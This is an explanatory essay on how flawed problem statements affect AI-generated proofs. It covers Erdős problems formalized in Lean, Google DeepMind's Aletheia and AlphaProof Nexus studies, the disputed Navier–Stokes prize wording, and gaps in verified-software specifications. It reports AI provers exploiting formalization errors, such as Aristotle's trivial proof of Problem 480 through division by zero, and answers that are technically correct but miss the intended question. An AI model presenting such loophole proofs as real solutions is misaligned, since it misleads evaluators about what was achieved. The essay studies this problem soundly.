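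Whether Lean's verdict was a false acceptance depends on what Erdős meant to ask in the later collections. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder problem and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. The easy argument does not appear in the 1996 paper, which is weak evidence that Erdős instead overlooked it and meant the easier question seriously.

### A wrong letter and a missing condition

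In Problem 480, the mistake was in the Lean translation. The problem is about an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1, and whether infinitely many pairs m and n satisfy

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

The Lean statement required m ≠ 0 when it should have required n ≠ 0. If n is 0, the left side is |xₘ − xₘ|, which is 0. The right side involves division by zero, which Lean defines as 0. The inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true for every m, so infinitely many pairs satisfy it.

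Harmonic claimed on its news page that Aristotle had solved multiple Erdős problems open for decades. The mathematician John Baez looked at three of the results and noted that for Problem 480, Aristotle had found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalization. Unlike the proof for Problem 124, this proof doesn't answer any question Erdős asked.

Problem 56 lacked a condition that a human reader would probably have supplied. The task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to N without including k + 1 numbers that are pairwise coprime, meaning that no two of them share a factor greater than 1. Erdős conjectured that the best choice is all the multiples of the first k primes. If k is 3 and N is 4, that choice is 2, 3 and 4, since the first three primes are 2, 3 and 5. But the larger set 1, 2, 3, 4 is also allowed, because 2 and 4 share a factor.

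This tiny example refutes the conjecture as written. The intended conjecture covers only values of N at least as large as the kth prime, which is 5 here. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian had already refuted the intended version with a much harder counterexample, for k = 212.

### The Google DeepMind study of 700 problems

Mistakes like these can outnumber real solutions. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tested Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and its own checking step kept 212 of them. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

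| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 79% missed the intended question. Of the other 13, five identified solutions that others had already published, four turned out to match earlier results, and four were apparently new, though two of those were partial.

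Most of the 50 misses came from definitions. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia, which often chose another valid meaning of a technical term. For example, "convolution" is a way of combining two functions. To find the value at 6, additive convolution uses pairs of numbers that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. A proof about one usually doesn't answer a question about the other. In these cases Erdős's question may have been sound, but the agent lacked information that the graders had, like the agents that failed SWE-bench tests that required a function name they had never seen.

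Other misses came from copying errors or omissions on the website or in Erdős's papers. The team found it easier to check the mathematics than to check whether answers addressed the intended problem or were already in the literature.

Formal proofs would have solved only part of this. In Asher's *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), another thread among Lean users, Joseph Myers pointed out that Lean could separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones but could not show whether a correct answer had proved anything interesting. Kevin Barreto, a member of the research team, had pushed for automatic translation into Lean, but the team decided against it because people would still have had to check every translated statement.

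### Problem 75

A faulty question can still be hard. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's *chromatic number* is the smallest number of colors needed to color its points so that joined points have different colors. An *independent set* is a group of points with no lines between them.

The question is whether a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, can have big independent sets in all its large finite pieces. More precisely, for every ε > 0, every piece with n points must have an independent set of more than n¹⁻ᵋ points once n is large enough.

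Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite piece that needs k colors, for k of at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A piece with 65,536 points therefore needs at most seven colors, and one of them must cover at least 9,363 points, which form an independent set. For a piece with n points, the number of colors needed grows no faster than log log n. This is much slower than nᵋ, so the independent sets eventually become as large as the problem requires.

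The argument is correct and not trivial. But outside experts consulted by the team said that the graph was also supposed to have ℵ₁ points. A graph that needs ℵ₁ colors must have at least ℵ₁ points but can have more, so the version without this condition allows more graphs.

Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with two colleagues and again in a 1995 paper. In another 1995 paper he omitted the condition. The website copied that version accurately, so comparing it with this paper would have revealed no mistake. To find the omission, the reviewers needed either the other papers or an expert who knew the problem's history.

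### Three sources of error

*Formal Conjectures* is a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 unsolved research problems. Its latest paper divides misformalizations into three levels according to where the mistake arose.

*Translation* errors occur when the original statement is accurate and explicit but the Lean version does not match it. To define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, one contributor required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient of zero for every power above its degree. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

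At the *underspecified* level, the original text is accurate but omits details that its author expected readers to know. *Source* errors are mistakes in the original text, as in Problem 75.

Problem 978 shows how many unstated details one sentence can conceal. It is about a polynomial f of degree k that cannot be factored into simpler polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. Consider

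f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial has degree 5 and cannot be factored, so the question is whether f(n) is often cube-free. But 8 divides any product of five consecutive whole numbers, so it divides f(n) for every n. Since 8 is 2³, f(n) is never cube-free, and the answer is no for a reason unrelated to the intended difficulty. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, the website added conditions that exclude such polynomials and require k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

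The collection's maintainers have corrected 291 misformalizations:

| Level | Type of error | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misreading how Lean groups symbols | 9 | 3.1% |
| Translation | Misunderstanding how Lean defines numbers or operations | 103 | 35.4% |
| Translation | Misrepresenting the original, for example by dropping a condition | 140 | 48.1% |
| Underspecified | Missing an unstated convention | 23 | 7.9% |
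| Source | Altering a problem as people repeat it | 15 | 5.2% |
| Source | Making a mathematical mistake in the original | 1 | 0.3% |

Translation errors make up 87% of the errors noticed so far. A Lean expert can find a translation error by comparing the formal statement with its source, but finding a source error may require knowledge of the subject and its history. Source errors could therefore be a larger share of the errors that remain unnoticed.

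### Using AI proofs to find errors

The maintainers try to prevent mistakes through human review and 2,144 small test statements, which check that definitions behave as expected. They also use AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, to try to prove or disprove each statement in the collection. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations.

This is to be expected if sound open problems are hard and faulty ones are often easy. Suppose a collection has 1,000 open problems, 50 of which have faulty statements, and a prover settles 40% of the faulty ones and 1% of the sound ones. It would then have 20 results on faulty statements and about 10 on sound ones, so about two-thirds of its results would concern faulty statements, even though only 5% of the statements are faulty. An evaluator needs to check the prover's successes first because the faulty statements are concentrated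 there, whereas wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam are concentrated among a strong model's failures.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine of 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems. Experts compared each of those nine statements with the original conjecture. The team also had Gemini translate 492 conjectures about number sequences into Lean for AlphaProof Nexus to attempt. The system first had to prove that each Lean definition produced the sequence's known opening terms, which would expose many wrong definitions.

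Two of the Erdős problems depended on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. If the share among the numbers up to N approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the *natural density*. If the share keeps fluctuating, the set still has an *upper density* and a *lower density*, the highest and lowest levels to which the share keeps returning. AlphaProof Nexus first found proofs using natural density. The problem statements were then changed to use lower density for Problem 125 and upper density for part (i) of Problem 741, and the system settled those versions too.

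The answer to Problem 741(i) depends on which kind of density is meant. The problem starts with a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. The question is whether A can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the answer is no for natural density and yes for upper density, and that the lower-density version is still open. They also note that the nine results belong to seven problems, of which only four were resolved without qualification. The status of Problem 741 depended on the interpretation, and the other two remained open because the system had settled only some parts or a variant.

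Sometimes the person who posed a problem can settle what it means. AlphaProof Nexus also solved a version of a problem by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions. Green told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. The researchers then found a possible counterexample to the complex version numerically, and the system proved that it worked. Nobody can ask Erdős, so Bloom and other specialists have to infer the intended question from old papers and from what would make the problem worth solving.

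### The audit of 100 statements

Formal Conjectures also offers fixed sets of 100 statements for comparing AI systems. The maintainers audited one set, made up of 50 research problems with known solutions and 50 simpler supporting statements. They found that 14 did not match their originals:

- seven had small changes in meaning but were at least as difficult;
- four were impossible to prove as written;
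- three were too weak.

The four unprovable statements are over-strict and limit a perfect system to 96%. The three weak ones are over-lenient and could each give a system credit for proving less than intended, though at most two allow a trivial shortcut. The maintainers conclude that these errors have minimal effect on their results. That is fair for large differences between systems, but the three weak statements could account for the gap between the best system and a close competitor. Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean tools scored highest, at 68%, and a development version of AlphaProof Nexus scored 66%.

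The 14% rate is a minimum, because the auditors may have missed some errors. It may also be too low for research problems, because people have already proved nearly all of the collection's test statements in Lean, which would have exposed many faults in them. If all 14 errors were in the 50 research problems, the rate among them would be 28%. Unsolved problems are harder to check, because there is no known proof to compare with the formal statement.

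### Versions that never change

The maintainers never correct a published version of the benchmark. Its label, such as "bench-v1-lean4.27.0", identifies the set of problems and the version of Lean. Corrections go into the next numbered set, so the faults found in version 1 remain there.

This keeps scores comparable. If the maintainers repaired a statement between two tests, one system might receive credit for a trivial proof while a later one faced the real problem. CORE-Bench had a similar problem with comparing scores after its team regraded one agent's answers by hand but left the other agents' automatic scores unchanged. But every new system tested on version 1 will face the same known errors. Evaluators could reduce the damage by also reporting a score that excludes the 14 unfaithful statements.

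A formal statement written before the proof is also useful when somebody announces a major result, because its author could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. OpenAI, for example, used the collection's existing statement for its work on the Navier–Stokes prize problem. A statement written in advance can still contain a mistake, however.

### Credit for answering a faulty question

A prover that refutes a faulty statement has completed its assigned task. The maintainers then correct the statement, and the problem is open again. In the main collection, proof links normally go beside the statements they prove, so a refutation of the old wording no longer has an obvious place. It may be recorded only in the edit history and old versions of the benchmark.

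A good reason not to count such a result as a solved Erdős problem is that a company could otherwise claim to have answered a decades-old question when its system had only found a wrong letter in the translation. But the result has some value, because the system found a mistake that the reviewers had missed. *Formal Conjectures* describes detecting flawed statements as "a valuable reasoning signal".

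Alexeev was willing for the website either to reword Problem 124 and leave it open or to list the two versions separately. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now has one statement that allows the power 1, credited to Alexeev using Aristotle, and another that does not.

Problem 728 shows why the corrected version needs its own entry. It asks for large whole numbers a, b and n such that a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, where a! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. The sum a + b must exceed n by more than a fixed multiple of log n, and neither a nor b can be too small compared with n. The original wording set no upper limit on a + b, so a = b = n was a solution, since both products then equal n! · n!. The corrected problem rules this out by keeping a + b close to n.

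In January 2026 Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve the corrected problem, and Aristotle checked the proof. Tao described the problem as solved "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. The entry "728: solved by AI" alone would not distinguish this proof from the trivial choice a = b = n.

Another way to avoid the dispute is to choose the intended version before any system attempts the problem. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom selected 68 open conjectures. When a problem had several possible meanings, he chose the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. He also reviewed the statements that Epoch AI's software had newly translated into Lean. The selection is still one person's judgment, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge, but developers know in advance which version will count. Epoch AI (2026) reported in late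 October that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 since August.

Careful selection will still miss some faulty statements, so evaluators need a way to report them. In the thread on Problem 124, Myers suggested testing a prover on the whole Formal Conjectures collection and publishing its successes, its failures and the misformalized statements it exposed. If a prover settled five intended problems and exposed eight faulty statements, evaluators could credit it for both without reporting 13 solved open problems.

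## The Navier–Stokes prize problem: a solution under the official wording

In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) offered a million dollars each in 2000. Some AI proofs of misformalized Erdős problems missed the intended question. This proof answers the official question as written, but there is a dispute about whether that question was the right one.

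The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity (internal friction) ν, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up friction, differences in pressure, and f, an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid keeps its volume as it moves. A flow is *smooth* if its velocity and pressure have no jumps or kinks, and neither do any of their rates of change. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time (a *blowup* or breakdown).

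### The four alternatives

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022 version). A solver must prove one of four statements:

| Alternative | Setting | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | None | From every smooth start, some flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every unit cube | None | The same as A |
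| C | Infinite space | Smooth, possibly zero | For at least one start and one force, no flow stays smooth forever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every unit cube | Smooth, possibly zero | The same as C |

Further conditions exclude unphysical cases. In infinite space, for example, the starting velocity must fade quickly with distance, and the flow's total energy must stay below some limit. The force in C and D must die away over time.

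Each alternative is the easier version for the person attempting it. A proof that flows stay smooth has fewer cases to cover if there is no force, and someone looking for a breakdown has more possible flows to try if a force is allowed. Fefferman wrote that the choice would give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem."

Because of this leeway, A and C could both be true. The opposite of A is that some flow breaks down *without* a force, whereas C is a weaker claim because it allows one. One team could have won the prize by proving that unforced flows always stay smooth, and another could have qualified by constructing a forced flow that breaks down. CMI's rules for this problem provide for "a resolution in either direction", which suggests that whoever drafted them had only two outcomes in mind.

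### A breakdown with a force

OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), proves C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region for a limited time. As time t approaches 1, the fluid's highest speed grows without limit while its total energy stays bounded, which proves C. Since all the motion is in a bounded region, a copy of it fits into every cube of a repeating pattern, which proves D.

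A breakdown would be easy to produce if the force could be anything. A mathematician could choose any flow that preserves volume, put it into the first equation, and call whatever is left over the force. But C requires a smooth force, and when a flow's speed becomes infinite, the leftover normally becomes infinite too. It is hard to find a flow that breaks down while the leftover stays smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that shrinks toward a point. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the vortex's radius and height shrink roughly as √τ, and its speed grows roughly as 1/√τ. When τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the speed rises about 100-fold and the volume of the core falls about a millionfold. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy of the core falls about 100-fold, which is how the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

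The leftover force would still become infinite in a ring around the core, so the construction adds a series of small oscillating pulses there. The pulses carry momentum in the amounts needed to cancel the infinite part, leaving a smooth force.

That force is essential to the example, because a fluid at rest with no force on it can stay at rest. Deleting the force from OpenAI's proof would therefore not answer the unforced question.

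### Why many specialists wanted the unforced answer

According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts write the problem without a force and had assumed that any breakdown would be the same with or without one. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes from a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, describes the problem in the usual way, as a question about how a fluid evolves from smooth initial data.

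Without a force, any breakdown has to come from the fluid's own motion. Fefferman made a similar point about walls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. If a fluid breaks down inside a container, contact with the walls may be the cause, but without walls "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff."

This objection is weaker against a smooth force than against a rough one. A smooth force stays finite, so it cannot directly push the fluid to infinite speed. In OpenAI's construction, a tiny force starts each pulse, which then grows by taking energy from the surrounding flow, though the force keeps correcting the flow.

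The unforced problem is also harder, because a solver can no longer put a smooth leftover into the force and must make it exactly zero. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that experts widely expected a breakdown with a smooth force, and that it should "even be possible to do without the forcing term". Tao regarded both goals as within reach, but the word "even" suggests that the second was more ambitious.

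### Reactions to the proof

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved." This is better evidence of intent than evaluators had for the imaginary airline's policy or for Erdős's ambiguous problems, because Fefferman wrote the question and was alive to see the answer. The quoted remark shows that he accepted the result as a solution, but it doesn't mention the force, so it doesn't show whether he meant the wording of C to allow a proof that relies so heavily on a force.

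Tao's *Localisation and Compactness Properties of the Navier-Stokes Global Regularity Problem* (2011) lists a breakdown with a smooth force among the results that would qualify for the prize. This reading of the official description predates OpenAI's proof by 15 years.

Scientific American reported on the day of the announcement that the problem was solved as written, but that some mathematicians might call this a loophole. Two weeks later, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), in the same magazine, described the proof as apparently eligible for the prize "but only by using a controversial loophole". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls OpenAI's announcement a milestone and says that a major open problem "may finally have been resolved."

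The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) has not taken a public position on the force. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 11, 2026) describes the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) still refers to "claims" of a solution and adds that the prize rules depend on both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, CMI listed the problem as "active" in late November, and nobody had received the prize.

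### The institute's discretion

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI)'s *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), a winning solution must have "satisfactorily answered the questions raised by" the official description, "as determined in the sole discretion of CMI." CMI may also "modify or interpret these Rules in its sole discretion." CMI does not have to explain its decision to the solver, and its deliberations normally stay confidential for 50 years.

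The rules also favor the official wording. Only a complete solution to a problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description" is eligible, and a paper that answers only closely related questions is not. A mathematician who solved a version outside the four alternatives would get nothing, even if specialists found that version more interesting. It would be hard to justify holding solvers to the text in that case and then rejecting a proof of C because specialists preferred a different question.

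But the founding statement in Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles's *The Millennium Prize Problems* makes members of the institute's boards responsible for preserving "the nature, the integrity, and the spirit of this prize," a duty that requires them to look beyond the text.

For most of the seven problems, the rules already cover an answer that exploits a flaw in the question. If a counterexample applies only to a special case, or if rewording the problem would avoid it, CMI can give its author a small award and leave the main prize unclaimed. This rule does not apply to Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, where a result in either direction gets the standard evaluation. If CMI decided that the forced proof did not address the central question, it would have to rely on its general discretion.

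Such discretion lets a prize body deal with unforeseen answers, but solvers cannot be sure in advance what will count. CMI at least has time to see how mathematicians respond, because it cannot award a prize until two years after a solution appears in a suitable refereed publication. OpenAI therefore could not receive one before September 2028.

### The unforced proof

On November 20, 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that a flow can break down with no outside force. They used AI heavily, and Lean can check a version of the proof. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) outlines the method. A computer builds an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution exists near it. Tao considers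 the general strategy clear but does not yet consider the paper a proper, professionally written proof.

An unforced breakdown that meets the official conditions also proves C or D, because the force in those alternatives may be zero. It refutes A or B as well, which the forced proof could not do. Before November, someone might still have proved A, leaving CMI with two valid solutions that seemed to give opposite answers. The new proof rules this out in the setting it covers.

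The dispute over wording matters less to mathematics than it did in September, because we now know that a smooth flow can break down with or without a force. But CMI must still decide which proof solved the prize problem, and that depends partly on the wording. If a forced breakdown counts, OpenAI had a solution ten weeks earlier. If CMI requires an unforced one, Buckmaster and Alpöge were first. CMI may also divide the prize. The November result doesn't show what Fefferman meant in 2000, because the two versions are different questions even though they have the same answer.

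The wording affects credit in another way too. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain, spent years developing breakdowns that rely on a force while most specialists ignored that option. According to Tao, they had already handled a smooth force in a simpler model of fluid moving through a porous material. For the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, they had needed a rough force, which the official problem description does not allow. Buckmaster and Alpöge then found a variant of the method that produces a breakdown of the Euler equations with a smooth force. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI concentrated on forces only after hearing about this work. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI acknowledges that rumors about Buckmaster and Alpöge inspired its effort.

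Whatever happened between the two teams, choosing C over A was a large part of the solution, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa made that choice first. CMI's rules require the institute to pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and allow it to include their authors in the award.

### Jormakka and the missing condition

The official description had caused trouble once before. In 2010 Jorma Jormakka, a Finnish researcher, published a paper in the *Electronic Journal of Differential Equations* as a solution to the repeating version of the problem. In Jormakka's flows, the velocity repeated from cube to cube, as Fefferman's conditions required, but the pressure did not. Fefferman had not stated that the pressure must repeat too.

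A simple example shows what this omission allows. Suppose that the whole fluid moves in one direction, x, at speed t/(1 − t). It starts at rest, reaches speed 1 at t = 0.5 and speed 9 at t = 0.9, and becomes infinitely fast at t = 1. The velocity is the same everywhere, so it repeats in every cube. There is no friction, because no part of the fluid moves relative to another. To satisfy the equations with no outside force, the pressure must be

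p = −x/(1 − t)².

This pressure keeps falling in the direction of motion, so it doesn't repeat. The example is a still fluid as seen from a vehicle that accelerates without limit, and it contains no turbulence, vortex or other interesting motion.

The example does not prove D, even under the original wording. D requires that *no* smooth flow lasts forever from the chosen start and force. The example has a runaway solution, but the fluid could also stay still forever, which is a smooth flow.

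Tao examined the gap in 2011 and called it the "technical loophole of non-periodic pressure". Because the condition is missing, a mathematician can make the whole fluid drift, as in the example, with pressure supplying the force. If the fluid moves quickly enough through a repeating pattern of forces, their effects largely average out. Tao used this idea to prove that the forced repeating problem, as originally worded, was equivalent to the unforced one. The omission made it easy to write down strange solutions, but it also made D harder to prove, because a solver had to rule out all the drifting flows as well.

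Tao repaired the problem by adding a standard formula for the pressure, which amounts to requiring the pressure to repeat. The official description now ends with a correction to the same effect. It says the further condition "should be made explicit", implying that Fefferman had always intended it. The correction itself seems to contain a small mistake, because it places the condition in equation 8, which covers the starting velocity and the force, while the requirements for a solution are in equation 10.

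CMI did not award a prize for Jormakka's paper, and mathematicians continued to treat the problem as open. By Tao's theorem, a forced breakdown could have proved the original version of D only if an unforced repeating flow could also break down. OpenAI's proof of D works because the correction restored the missing condition. Its proof of C did not depend on the correction, because in infinite space the energy limit already excludes a fluid that drifts as a whole.

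### An oversight and a written option

In both episodes, a solver used something that the official wording allowed but most specialists did not have in mind. Jormakka's flows relied on a loophole, because Fefferman left out the condition on pressure by accident and the flows led to a result he meant to prevent. OpenAI's proof is harder to describe that way, since Fefferman deliberately offered the forced version and welcomed the solution. The force appears in the first equation, in separate conditions on its smoothness and decay, and in the wording of C and D.

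Critics of the forced proof can still argue that Fefferman allowed a force on a mistaken assumption. The force was meant as a convenience that kept "the heart of the problem", and few people expected a solution to depend on it. If the heart of the problem is what a fluid does by itself, C was too lenient from the start, even though Fefferman wrote it that way on purpose.

That would be a reason to word a future prize differently, but a weak reason to reject this solution. Nobody who understood the repeating problem was relying on a pressure that falls forever, so CMI could add the missing condition without changing the task. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had based years of research on a force that the official description explicitly allowed. Disallowing that force after somebody had succeeded would have changed the question they and others had set out to answer.

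## Verified software: proofs against incomplete specifications

To prove software correct, programmers write a description of what it should do, the *specification*, in a formal language, and a tool checks a proof that the program meets it. Such a proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. But a specification, like a mathematical problem, can lack a condition that its author took for granted, so a program can meet the specification and still be wrong.

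### Sorting a list

A specification usually has a *precondition* P, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition* Q, which describes what must be true of the output. To verify a program f is to prove that

for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, f(x)) is true.

A program can sort a list of numbers by moving each one in turn to its place among those before it. The proof that it works shows that one statement stays true throughout the run. The statement is that after the program has handled k numbers, the first k positions hold the same k numbers as at the start, now in order. This is true when k = 1. If it is true for k numbers, and the program puts the next number just before the first larger one (or after all k if none is larger), it is true for k + 1. When k reaches the length of the list, the whole list is in order. In Dafny, a language designed for such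 proofs, a person or an AI model supplies the statement and the tool checks each step.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets it, because an empty list has no two items out of order. The specification's author can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the requirement on counts, a program that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would still pass.

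For plain numbers, these two conditions leave only one possible output, but records can have ties. If the input is Ana (30), Ben (25) and Cal (30), and the program sorts by age, Ben must come first, but Ana and Cal can follow in either order. The specification's author might add a rule that equal items must keep their original order. Merge sort does this, but the usual versions of quicksort and heapsort may not, so the new rule would reject both. The rule is right if the list was alphabetical and people of the same age should stay in that order, but too strict if ties can come in any order.

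Even the repaired specification has no time limit. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement until it found one in order, although 20 different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. Some proofs show only that the output is right *if* the program finishes, so a program that runs forever passes too.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all of which had machine-checked proofs. A distributed system spreads a service over several computers so that it keeps working when one of them fails.

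The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and formed guesses about what might be missing. They then ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, cut disk writes short and produced false error codes. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
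|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No requirement to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Assumptions about the surrounding system | 11 | A server that expected every message to arrive in one piece |

The specification bug in the table was in IronFleet. If a client computer sends "add one" to a counter, gets no reply and sends the request again, the server should count it only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value.

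IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. They argued that they had not set out to prove protection against repeats, and that the application using IronFleet could provide it. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect this protection. If the developers are right about their intent, the specification was accurate, but a user could easily have relied on a guarantee it did not contain. The developers added a comment to the code to make this clear.

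The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded", and anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The check should have confirmed that the photo was there, but it confirmed only that the post was not empty. The program had already established this, so the check could never fail.

Neither specification bug had produced a wrong result in the existing systems, but nine of the 11 bugs in the surrounding layer made servers crash or hang. One of Verdi's bugs destroyed data because the server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk. The proofs relied on assumptions about how the network, disk and memory behaved, and the unverified code did not ensure that those assumptions held.

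The proofs were still valuable. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistake in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, the complicated rules that keep the computers consistent. In four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 such bugs in one year of reports. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. But they suggest that the verified systems had fewer of these bugs because verified code can fail only if a programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or tool happens to hide it.

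Similar gaps still turn up outside the proved code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a buffer overflow, a write beyond the end of a block of memory, in the support code that runs with Lean programs. Automatically generated inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed the bug.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This *handshake* confirms that both know the network's secret and gives them a fresh key for encrypting traffic. In 2005 researchers at Stanford University published a proof that the key stays secret and that each side is really talking to the other.

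In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven found that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key resets a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. If they repeat, the attacker may be able to read some of the traffic. Both proved properties remain true, because the attacker never learns the key or impersonates either side during the handshake.

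The proof did not cover when a device installs the key or how it uses the key afterward. Users want their messages to stay private, which requires more than a secret key. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with updates that stop a device from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a proof for the repaired protocol that covers key installation and the counters.

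### The eBPF verifier's false rejections

A verifier can also reject a program that meets both the intent and the specification. Linux's eBPF feature lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the machine or expose private data. Before running a program, the kernel's eBPF verifier follows the possible paths through it and tracks the range of values each variable can have. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access is within bounds and that the program will finish.

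Suppose a program has a table of 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15. It receives a number x between 0 and 10, calculates y = 10 − x, and reads entry x + y. This is always entry 10, so the program is safe. But a verifier that tracks the variables separately records only that x and y are each between 0 and 10. It calculates that their sum could be as high as 20 and rejects the program. The programmer can get the program accepted by adding a check that the entry number is below 16, even though the check will always succeed.

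The verifier also stops after examining a million instructions, so it rejects some safe programs because they have too many paths. Better analysis can reduce such rejections but can't eliminate them in general, because no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe. A checker that always gives an answer and never accepts an unsafe program must therefore reject some safe ones.

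The kernel's developers would rather the verifier reject a safe program than accept an unsafe one, because accepting an unsafe program would do more damage. Mistakes in the verifier's range calculations have still occasionally let unsafe programs through. A refusal means only that the verifier could not establish safety, so counting every refused program as unsafe would overstate the number of faults.

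### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs limited verification to small or especially important programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean.

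The specifications came from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The libraries already had such tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for finding bugs in open-source software. Anthropic and Theorem converted the tests automatically into formal properties. The tests therefore determined much of what Claude would have to prove, although they had been written for a different purpose.

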